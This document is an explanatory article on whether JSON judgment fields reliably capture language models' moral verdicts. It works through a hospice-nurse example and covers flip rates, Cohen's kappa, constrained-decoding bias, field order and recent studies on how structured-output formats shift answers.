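# Do JSON judgment fields reliably capture a language model's moral evaluation?

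## What a JSON judgment field is and what it is meant to record

A judgment field is a named slot in a language model's structured output that holds the model's moral judgment of a case. Researchers who study language models' moral views, and developers who build products on these models, often take the value in that field as the model's view without checking further. This assumes that the model would give the same judgment if asked in another way.

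Suppose a hospice patient with a day to live asks her nurse whether her son is coming. The nurse knows that he has refused. She tells the patient that he is on the road, and the patient dies that night, calm. A researcher gives this invented case to a model, asks for a moral assessment, and receives:

`{"verdict": "wrong", "severity": 7, "explanation": "..."}`

The researcher's prompt consists of the story, the question and the instructions on how to answer. The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The reply here uses JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format in which braces enclose name-value pairs. *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes JSON as one of the most widely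 used formats for exchanging data between applications. The model generates the braces, the quotation marks and the word "wrong" token by token, just as it would generate an essay. When it reaches the value of the first field, the field's name, "verdict", is already part of the text and affects the probabilities for the next token.

A schema specifies which fields an output must have, their order, and the values each may take. For the nurse, it might require a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong", a severity from 1 to 10, and a free-text explanation. Programmers call a closed list of values, like the verdict's, an enum. Developers can describe the layout in the prompt, which is a format request, or enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it. The schema is one part of the elicitation format, which covers everything about how someone asks for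 a judgment and how the model returns it, except the case itself.

### Why people ask for a field

The simplest reason to put a judgment in JSON is that programs cannot act on prose. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, another developers' guide, lists what goes wrong without an enforced schema: broken syntax, missing fields, inconsistent data types, and extra code to handle errors and retry. An application that sends every case of severity 7 or more to a human reviewer needs a number in a known place. The same is true of judge models, which grade or sort the output of other models, because a program has to collect the grades.

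Researchers ask for judgments in JSON mostly because they collect too many to read by hand. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and created up to eleven altered versions of each. Four models judged the results, returning a JSON object with a categorical verdict and a one-paragraph explanation for each judgment. There were 129,156 judgments in total. Researchers who build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for comparing models, also need answers that can be compared across models.

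The fields can hold more than a verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) used one JSON format to ask six models to name the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights adding up to 100, supply reasons, reach an overall judgment and list further information that would be useful. They object to evaluations that consider only the verdict. They point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, so it would not be considered good at arithmetic.

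### Three things "reliable" can mean

Calling the nurse verdict reliable may mean only that the model answers "wrong" again when the researcher resends the identical prompt. Even this can fail, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and setting it to zero should remove it, but in practice it does not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different completions.

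A stricter meaning is that the verdict stays the same across logically equivalent formats, where an answer in one determines the answer in the other. The researcher could leave the nurse's actions unchanged and replace the verdict field with one called "acceptable" that takes true or false, put the explanation before the verdict, or reverse the order of the permitted values.

The third meaning is that the field matches what the model writes when nobody imposes a format. If asked an open question about the nurse's conduct, a model may write four paragraphs on honesty and mercy. A person or a second model must then code that answer into a category such as "wrong". This step, called transcription, introduces its own errors.

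A field can be reliable in one of these ways and unreliable in another. A model that put "wrong" into any field named "verdict" would be perfectly consistent, but its answer wouldn't depend on the story. Another model might condemn the nurse under twenty JSON layouts but decline to do so in prose. Even basic checks are often missing from published instruments. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier tools for eliciting values from models and found statistics on measurement stability for only three.

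### Why there is no answer key

OpenAI's guide illustrates its feature with a mathematics tutor that solves 8x + 7 = −23 and puts the result, x = −15/4, in a field called "final_answer". If a new layout produced a different number, the layout would have caused an error, which anyone could show by substituting that number into the equation.

Nobody can check the nurse's case against an agreed answer, because thoughtful people disagree about merciful lies to the dying. If the field reads "wrong" and the prose reads as approval, the two conflict, but no outside fact settles which one the format distorted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that correctness is undefined in normative judgment, so researchers cannot dismiss a model's sensitivity to presentation as noise around a true answer. Researchers can still measure consistency. Didenko and colleagues test models on choices where both options are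 legitimate. They score a model by how often it picks one side, and treat that score as meaningful only if it holds steady when incidental features change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing whether models notice morally relevant features. It compares using a judge model to students marking each other's homework, and explains that this doesn't solve the problem because researchers would first have to know that the judge was itself morally sensitive.

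Some moral cases come close to having an answer key. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents 687 scenarios in which human annotators clearly preferred one of two actions, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither action was clearly preferable. If a format led the model to choose not to stop for the pedestrian, we could fairly say that the format caused a mistake. The second group includes the question of whether to tell a white lie, and the nurse's case belongs there too.

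### Flip rate, noise floor and kappa

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two conditions. If a researcher gives a model 100 cases in two formats and 20 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 20%. Some of those 20 might have differed even if the format had stayed the same. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that differ when the researcher runs the same prompt again, and only flips above that share are evidence that the format affected the verdicts.

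Noise floors vary considerably between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) resubmitted identical prompts days or weeks apart and found that answers agreed 97.5% of the time for one model, 98.8% for another and 85.6% for a third, which gives noise floors of 2.5%, 1.2% and 14.4%. A 10% flip rate after a change of format would be well above the noise floor for the first two models but below it for the third.

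The floor also depends on how a study computes it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered post three times and counted it as unstable if any run differed. Across four models, all since replaced by newer ones, this gave floors from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 8.3%. Trivial edits to a post, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they read as largely noise. Retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is clearly more than noise. But three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When one of three runs differs, only two of the three possible pairs conflict, so a pairwise count would lower the average floor to about 5.5%. That is below the 7.5% for trivial edits, so those edits may have had a small effect.

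Raw agreement has a further weakness, which is that two formats can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each format returns each verdict. If the two formats agree on 80 of 100 cases, p_o is 0.8. If each format returns "wrong" for half of the 100 cases and the verdicts are unrelated, both would be expected to return "wrong" in 0.5 × 0.5 of cases and "not wrong" in another 0.5 × 0.5, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

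If both formats instead return "wrong" for 90 of the 100 cases and still agree on 80, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 cases, and kappa drops to about −0.11. The flip rate is 20% in both examples, but in the second the two formats never agree that an act is "not wrong", and raw agreement is high only because both return "wrong" so often. For comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found agreement of 63.4% to 77.3% and kappa of 0.32 to 0.62 when they compared their four models with each other on identical posts. Neither kappa nor the flip rate measures which of two formats is better.

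### Where the worry came from

Researchers have been concerned for a few years about how the format of moral questions affects language models' answers. When Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models, they already knew that a question's wording and the order of its options could sway the answer, so they asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. They sampled several replies per form, mapped each reply to one of the two actions, and averaged the resulting probabilities over the six forms. The average estimates the model's stance, meaning how far it favours one action over the other across equivalent formats.

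If one model chooses honesty half the time under every form, and another always chooses it under three forms and never under the other three, both average 0.5, even though the first is undecided and the second is decided under each form but contradicts itself between them. To tell such models apart, the survey also measured how uncertain a model was within each form and how far its answers under each form differed from the average. Even on the clear-cut scenarios, three small OpenAI models were confident within each form but inconsistent between forms.

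Most of the 2023 models showed no firm preference on the ambiguous scenarios, but newer models tend to. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied the same averaging to 22 mostly newer models on a subset of those scenarios, and 19 of them leaned towards keeping the moral rule at stake. Format effects can still be present when the average is firm, since a model that reversed its answer under one form in six would average 0.83, which looks decisive.

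In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how language models respond when they are not forced to choose from a fixed list of answers. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which offers four levels of agreement or disagreement and no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four. This is a forced choice, which leaves the model no way to abstain or qualify its answer. When Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction to choose but kept the four options, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the most compliant model gave one about three-quarters of the time. Neutral and ambivalent responses counted as invalid, although both are respectable positions on a political question.

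The researchers then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b, to take a clear side in free-form writing, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in prose. No proposition moved the other way, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The shift cannot be attributed to the answer options alone, because writing a blog post is also a different situation from answering a questionnaire. The prose answers also varied with small changes to the writing prompt, with GPT-3.5 both agreeing and disagreeing on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

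### What a moral evaluation should establish

By 2026 this fragility had become part of a broader criticism of how researchers test models on ethics. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in Nature by Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper calls for tests built on questions that models cannot have seen in training. The tests should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details to see whether the model distinguishes them. For example, if someone lies to their spouse, it matters morally whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Tuesday. Because models can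 give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form, evaluators should also check whether answers stay consistent across different wordings and prompt formats.

On that view, the layout of the answer is as morally irrelevant as the day of the week. If a model calls the nurse's lie "wrong" under one field name and fine under another, something other than the lie is determining the verdict. But consistent verdicts would not establish competence either. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, a difficulty that the roadmap describes and that Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise as the facsimile problem in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes the same limit in its own test, which checks whether a model's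 choices fit a consistent ranking of moral wrongs. Passing is necessary for that kind of competence but not sufficient, because a process with no moral content could also produce an orderly ranking. Similarly, a model might return "wrong" for the nurse's lie under every layout tested because its training text contained many warnings against lying to patients.

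## How a request for JSON and an enforced schema each change an answer

Many applications both ask for JSON and enforce a schema through constrained decoding. These act at different points in generation, so they can change a verdict in different ways. Researchers have measured their effects separately on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and word choice, but not on moral cases.

### Asking for JSON

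A format request works only by changing the text that the model continues. If a prompt ends by asking what the model thinks of the nurse's conduct, the most likely next tokens begin a paragraph of prose. If it ends with an instruction to reply only in JSON, with a field named "verdict", the most likely next token is an opening brace. The model then writes the field name and a quotation mark before giving its verdict, so the text just before the verdict looks more like a database record than a conversation about a deathbed. The request doesn't force the model to comply, so the model may put the object inside a code block, add a sentence before it, or write an essay instead.

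Adding a request for JSON changes the distribution of answers from p(answer | case, question) to p(answer | case, question, request), where the bar means "given". How much the two distributions differ depends on what the model learned in training about how JSON replies usually go, so the only way to find out is to run both prompts and compare the answers.

### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding leaves the prompt alone and intervenes after the model has computed its probabilities for the next token:

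1. The software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema, and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
2. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It picks the next token from what is left.

A JSON value that has to be an object or a list, for example, must open with a brace or a bracket, so everything else disappears at the first step. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, use this example to explain local masking, which has the formula:

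q(v | h) = p(v | h) × allowed(v, h) / Z(h)

Here h is the text so far and v is a candidate next token. The function allowed(v, h) equals 1 if some valid output begins with h followed by v, and 0 otherwise. Z(h) is the total probability the model assigns to the allowed tokens. The masking is local because the software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

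The alternative is exact conditioning on valid outputs:

p(x | valid) = p(x) × valid(x) / P(valid)

In this formula, x is a complete output, valid(x) is 1 or 0, and P(valid) is the total probability of all valid outputs. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution by letting the model write freely and discarding every output that breaks the schema, but it may have to generate many outputs to get a valid one. In one case reported in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 free samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the required grammar. Dang and colleagues believe that the popular open-source tools and the commercial services, including OpenAI's, mask locally instead.

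The two formulas can give very different probabilities. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, imagine a model that writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any string starting with 1. Exact conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Local masking permits both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so half of its outputs start with 0. The grammar then allows only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

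### A verdict list with a word missing

The same thing can happen in a judgment field. Suppose a model, asked for a short verdict on the nurse without an enforced schema, answers "wrong" with probability 0.55, "acceptable" with 0.40 and "wrong_but_excusable" with 0.05 (invented numbers). The developer then enforces a schema that omits plain "wrong".

| Verdict | Free generation | Local masking | Exact conditioning |
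|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| "acceptable" | 40% | 40% | 89% |
| "wrong_but_excusable" | 5% | 60% | 11% |

We can explain the 60% by assuming that "wrong" is a single token and that both condemning verdicts begin with it. The first token of the value is then "acceptable" with probability 0.40 or "wrong" with probability 0.60. The software blocks neither, because either could still lead to a permitted value. After "wrong", the model without the schema would close the quotation mark with probability 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92%. The software blocks that because it would complete a forbidden verdict. The only continuation left is "_but_excusable", whose probability rises from about 8% to 100%.

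Exact conditioning discards the outputs whose answer was plain "wrong" and keeps the proportions among the rest, so "wrong_but_excusable" gets 0.05 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 11%.

In general, local masking divides the free probability of each permitted answer by the product of the Z values along its path. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that this product differs between valid answers, so masking changes their relative odds. Masking blocks no tokens along the path to "acceptable", so all its Z values are 1 and its probability stays at 0.40. The path to "wrong_but_excusable" includes one step where the allowed tokens held only a twelfth of the probability, so masking multiplies its probability by twelve. Exact conditioning divides both probabilities by the same number, 0.45, so the odds stay at eight to one.

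*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows formally that software could correct local masking by weighting each candidate token by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would produce a valid output. In the example, the weights are 1 for "acceptable" and 1/12 for "wrong", which restores the odds to 0.40 against 0.05. Long outputs have too many possible continuations for anyone to compute these weights exactly. Özgü and colleagues trained a small add-on model to estimate them. In their tests with computer-code grammars, it cut the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance from the exact distribution, to about a quarter or a fifth of what plain masking left. For a judgment field consisting of one short value, rejection sampling may be practical. In the example, 45% of free answers are valid, so getting a valid one takes about two attempts on average.

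The distortion is even larger at temperature zero. The software always picks the likeliest token, so it picks "wrong", and the schema then allows only "wrong_but_excusable". The field contains that verdict every time, although the model would give it only one time in twenty without the schema. A researcher who reran the prompt to measure noise would see no variation.

The result also depends on how the values are spelled. If the developer had called the value "excusable_wrong", and the model's free probabilities had stayed the same, the forbidden "wrong" would not share its first token with any permitted value. The software would block it at that token, and local masking would give the same 11% as exact conditioning.

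That 11% misrepresents the model's view. When its answers are unconstrained, the model condemns the nurse 60% of the time, counting answers with and without an excuse. Local masking preserves the 60% but attaches an excuse that the model rarely offered. Exact conditioning preserves the odds between the two permitted answers, so the model appears to approve of her 89% of the time. Both distortions occur because the list omits condemnation without an excuse, and no decoding method can produce a verdict that isn't on the list.

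It follows from the formula that, for a fixed prompt, enforcement cannot change the probability of any verdict by more than the share of free outputs that break the schema, because it changes an output only when the model would otherwise have picked a forbidden token. In the example, 55% of free outputs break the schema, and the probability of "wrong_but_excusable" rises by the full 55 points. If only 2% broke it, no verdict's probability could change by more than 2 points.

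### The first reports of harm

The debate over whether structured output harms a model's answers began with reasoning tasks. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. They compared free text, format requests and JSON mode, a setting that makes a commercial service return valid JSON. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. One of the worst reasoning results occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field.

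Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a stake in the outcome. Kurt's main objection was that the free and structured conditions used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts included an instruction to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or give the schema. Kurt reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on all three. For example, it scored 77% against 73% for free output on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names.

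In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's finding for Llama, then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o-mini. The format made little difference on two of them. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% with free text and 90% with an enforced JSON schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 93% and 66%. Kurt was therefore right about the original comparison, but better prompts did not remove the effect from every model.

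### Measuring the request and the decoder separately

All these comparisons mixed the effect of asking for JSON with the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects in *The Format Tax*. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The models answered first freely, then with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same request while the decoder enforced the format. Any drop in performance between the first and second conditions is due to the request, and any further drop in the third is due to enforcement. The researchers didn't include enforcement without a request because it produced incoherent text.

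Six of the models were open-weight, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. On the reasoning tasks, the request for JSON lowered these models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the decoder lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format tested, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was already present with the request alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the decoder was on.

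When an output did not parse, Lee and colleagues extracted the answer by other means, so broken JSON did not automatically count as a wrong answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, yet accuracy was 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% for free answers. With so many invalid outputs to correct, enforcement could have changed many answers, but it seems mostly to have fixed the formatting.

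Part of the reason a request for JSON alone makes a model worse at mathematics may be that it shortens the working. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often, more than 40% of the time, where the format had changed the answer's length the most. This pattern was almost identical with and without enforcement, which again suggests that the request is responsible. It is only a correlation, though, and hard questions might produce both unusual lengths and unstable answers.

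Answering first and reformatting second recovered most of the loss, while adding a description of the schema or worked examples to the prompt did not. In this procedure, the model answers a prompt that doesn't mention format, and a second call converts the answer. Compared with producing the format in one pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its visible reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Some designs fit both stages into a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that ends its reply, and only then enforce the schema. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on grade-school mathematics this way, compared with 48.9% when the schema also constrained its reasoning.

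The two-pass procedure would be harder to apply to the nurse case. A solution to a mathematics problem ends in a number that the second pass only has to copy, but an open answer about the nurse may contain no verdict to copy.

Among the closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points from the request. Three newer ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1 and 3 points on average. But when the decoder enforced XML on GPT-5.4-nano, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of a solution. Enforced JSON did not cause this drop. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's training on structured output had concentrated on JSON. They could not explain why the newer closed models generally resist the loss, and four models from three companies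 are too few to show that it has disappeared.

The writing tasks are a little closer to moral evaluation because they have no answer key. Asking for LaTeX lowered a judge model's scores by roughly 5 to 16 points, even when the judge saw the text without markup. The hidden scratchpad did not help here, and sometimes made the scores worse. The closed model GPT-5-nano also lost about 5 points on this task.

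### When enforcement helps

In apparent contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) found that enforcing a schema maintains or improves accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The paper also proves that if the prompt and reasoning are fixed and the schema permits the right answer, local masking never makes that answer less likely, because it divides the answer's probability by a product of Z values, none of which can exceed 1.

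Both studies attribute most of the gap between free and structured answers to the prompt. They differ on whether enforcement then helps, and much of that disagreement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the program could not extract it in the specified format, so JSON inside a code block failed. Under that rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on grade-school mathematics with a JSON request alone and 86.7% with enforcement, although it could do arithmetic in both conditions. The gain matters to a developer whose program needs parseable output, but it provides little evidence about whether the decoder changed what the model would have answered.

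Giving the decoder information about the solution produced a different kind of gain. On the last-letter puzzle, allowing only four-letter answers raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0% in one setting. A closed list of verdicts is the same kind of constraint, since it restricts the answer's content as well as its layout. The puzzle uses four names, so the right answer always has four letters, but nothing comparable guarantees that "acceptable" and "wrong_but_excusable" cover the defensible views of the nurse.

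The proof gives no reassurance on this point because its inequality holds for every permitted answer, right or wrong. Masking never lowers the probability of any answer the schema allows. In the invented example, it raises the probability of "wrong_but_excusable" from 5% to 60%. Enforcement helps only if the schema keeps the right answer and drops wrong ones, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the guarantee fails when the schema excludes the right answer.

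They also ran a small test that resembles the case of the missing verdict. The prompt asked four models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Impressive", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though suitable synonyms were available for every review. When the decoder allowed only the two original labels, accuracy barely changed.

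Enforcing a schema can lower accuracy more in very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Replacing a request for JSON with an enforced schema containing only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. A program that checked only the format would have reported an improvement. One of the three models did better under enforcement because its answers to the plain request were so poor.

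Ray's most dramatic result is harder to interpret. A 1.5-billion-parameter model filled in calendar entries correctly 91.5% of the time when asked for JSON, but only 48.0% of the time when the decoder enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Yet all 200 outputs had already satisfied the schema without enforcement, so the decoder would have had almost no violations to block, and masking alone cannot explain the 43.5-point drop. The software may have enforced more than the schema requires, such as a fixed order of fields or particular spacing. Ray did find that one model's accuracy differed between two decoding programs. Two products with the same model and schema could therefore return different verdicts if their decoding software differs.

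A request for JSON may have very little effect on a stronger model. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used methods from causal inference to test GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on eight reasoning datasets. They varied the output format and the wording of the instructions independently, and tested whether each made a difference. Across 24 pairings of a dataset with JSON, XML or YAML, the format had a detectable effect in 2 at the stricter threshold of statistical significance and 3 at the looser one, about what chance alone would produce. The paper's figure of 43 out of 48 scenarios with no detectable effect counts each pairing twice, once per threshold. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was affected even less, while smaller models showed effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

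However, a format can change individual answers without affecting accuracy. For each set of instructions, Yuan and colleagues compared formats using McNemar's test, which checks whether the number of answers that went from right to wrong clearly differs from the number that went from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues used the same test. If a format made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the test would show no difference, whereas a flip rate for moral verdicts would count all twenty such changes.

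### Questions with no wrong answer

A format could change which of several equally good answers a model gives without changing its accuracy. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested for this effect with 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times in plain chat and four times with an added instruction to reply in JSON, which no software enforced.

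Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, a measure in bits of how unusual it was among the answers of the other 43 models. The models' answers were more alike in JSON than in chat. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, which is roughly the difference between an answer that makes up 29% of the other models' replies and one that makes up 33%. Most of the change came from models that gave unusual answers in chat. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while models that already gave the common answers hardly changed. Only six models changed by a statistically significant amount on their own, all towards the common answers.

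In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON, where it made up a larger share of answers. The other three categories had no strong favourite in chat. For insects, "ant" led in chat with 43% of answers, and "butterfly" led in JSON with 60%.

Individual models could change much more than the averages suggest. Parikh identified 144 stable defaults, cases where a model repeatedly gave the same unusual answer in chat, and sampled each one twenty more times in each format. JSON significantly shifted 76 of them (53%), compared with a false-alarm rate of about 10% for the test. In 29% of cases, the model switched to the answer most models give. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all twenty chat samples and "apple" in all twenty JSON samples. New defaults also appeared in JSON, where Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean as a colour,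 though it never did in chat. Parikh selected these 144 cases for being unusual, so the 53% does not mean that JSON changes half of all answers.

The effects of other formats varied. The table shows the average change in surprisal relative to chat, counting only models that used the format at least 90% of the time. It also shows the share of replies to "Pick a word" that were "serendipity".

| Reply format | Change in surprisal (bits) | "serendipity" |
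|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09, not significant | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09, not significant | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

All the formats except the square brackets are standard ways to write data as text. Developers train models to reply in JSON and XML when they call tools or return structured output, whereas models mostly read YAML and CSV. Parikh therefore attributes most of the effect to training on JSON and XML replies. The last column doesn't fully fit this explanation, because YAML and CSV also concentrated the answers to "Pick a word". Models may have learned from ordinary text that data fields tend to hold the standard value. Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so some of the differences might come from the wording. Parikh also has no firm explanation for why square brackets made the answers more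 varied.

Enforcing a schema had almost no effect beyond that of requesting JSON. Across the 36 models whose providers support enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with a request and 1.53 with an enforced schema. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the request accounts for most of the effect, but enforcement had little to change in this experiment because nearly all the models already produced the requested JSON and the field accepted any word. The experiment did not test a schema that restricted the answer itself, such as one that permitted only "oak" and "birch".

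### What carries over to a moral verdict

None of these studies had models judge whether an act was right or wrong. Some of their findings still apply to moral judgments, most clearly the arithmetic of masking, because the formula is the same whatever the tokens spell. If a schema omits a verdict the model favours, masking redistributes that verdict's probability among the allowed options, as in the nurse example. How often this happens depends on how often an unconstrained model would give a verdict outside the list, which these experiments did not measure.

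They also show that asking for JSON can change an answer even without constrained decoding. If enforced JSON and free prose produce different verdicts in a study, the difference cannot be attributed to constrained decoding unless the study also tested requesting JSON without enforcing it. Turning off enforcement while keeping the request would not restore the verdict the model gives in chat.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to moral judgments. Lee and colleagues' 3.9 points are a net loss of correct answers, which cannot be converted into a flip rate for cases without an answer key. A format that shortens a model's working might change its verdict on a case with many details to weigh, but might not if the verdict does not depend on the working. Lee and colleagues' finding that the decoder adds only 1.6 points applies to schemas that control layout. They warn against extending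 it to schemas that control content, such as a closed list of verdicts.

A model's unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that the format leaves its verdicts unaffected. Claude Haiku 4.5, which both Lee and colleagues and Parikh tested, lost no accuracy under JSON, but its answers to Parikh's prompts became more repetitive. The average number of different answers in four attempts fell from about 1.7 to 1.3. The same model can solve problems equally well in both formats and still choose differently when several answers are acceptable, as in the nurse's case.

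Like moral dilemmas, Parikh's prompts have no agreed answer. But a request to name a fruit gives no reason to choose mango over apple, so a slight effect of the format can decide the answer. The story of the nurse gives reasons on both sides, and the format may have much less effect on a model that responds strongly to them. If JSON did pull moral verdicts towards the most common answer, models would agree more in JSON than in chat on the same ambiguous cases, and a survey conducted in JSON would overstate how far they share a moral outlook.

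## How field order and the placement of instructions change a moral verdict

A schema sets the order of its fields, and the prompt's writer chooses where to put the instructions for filling them in. Neither choice adds information about the case, but when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both with four models from 2024 and 2025, each change altered more than a fifth of the verdicts on everyday moral conflicts.

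### Why order matters to a model that writes left to right

Most language models write from left to right and cannot go back to revise a token. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

They give JSON schemas with a fixed order of fields as an example of a layout that can force a model to write a result before the material it depends on. For a judgment field, let c be the prompt, including the case, v the verdict and e the explanation. If the verdict comes first, the model's reply has the probability

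p(v, e | c) = p(v | c) × p(e | c, v)

The verdict depends only on the prompt, and the explanation depends on the verdict. If the explanation comes first, the probability is

p(e, v | c′) = p(e | c′) × p(v | c′, e)

where c′ is the same prompt with the opposite order requested. Now the verdict depends on whichever explanation the model happened to write. Its overall probability is a sum over all the explanations the model might have written:

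p(v | c′) = Σₑ p(e | c′) × p(v | c′, e)

Suppose a model explains its view of the nurse's lie before giving a verdict. In this invented example, 60% of its explanations focus on honesty and 40% on mercy, and it returns "wrong" after 90% of the honesty explanations and 25% of the mercy ones. The probability of "wrong" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64. If the verdict comes first, the same model might return "wrong" with probability 0.8. The two probabilities can differ because the model computes them from different text. They would have to match if both orders followed the same joint distribution of verdicts and explanations, because a joint probability can be factored in either order.

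Field order also changes where random sampling affects the verdict. When the verdict comes first, the model produces "acceptable" in one run in five, then writes an explanation to fit. When the explanation comes first, an early word such as "honesty" or "comfort" can determine which argument the model develops, and therefore which verdict it reaches.

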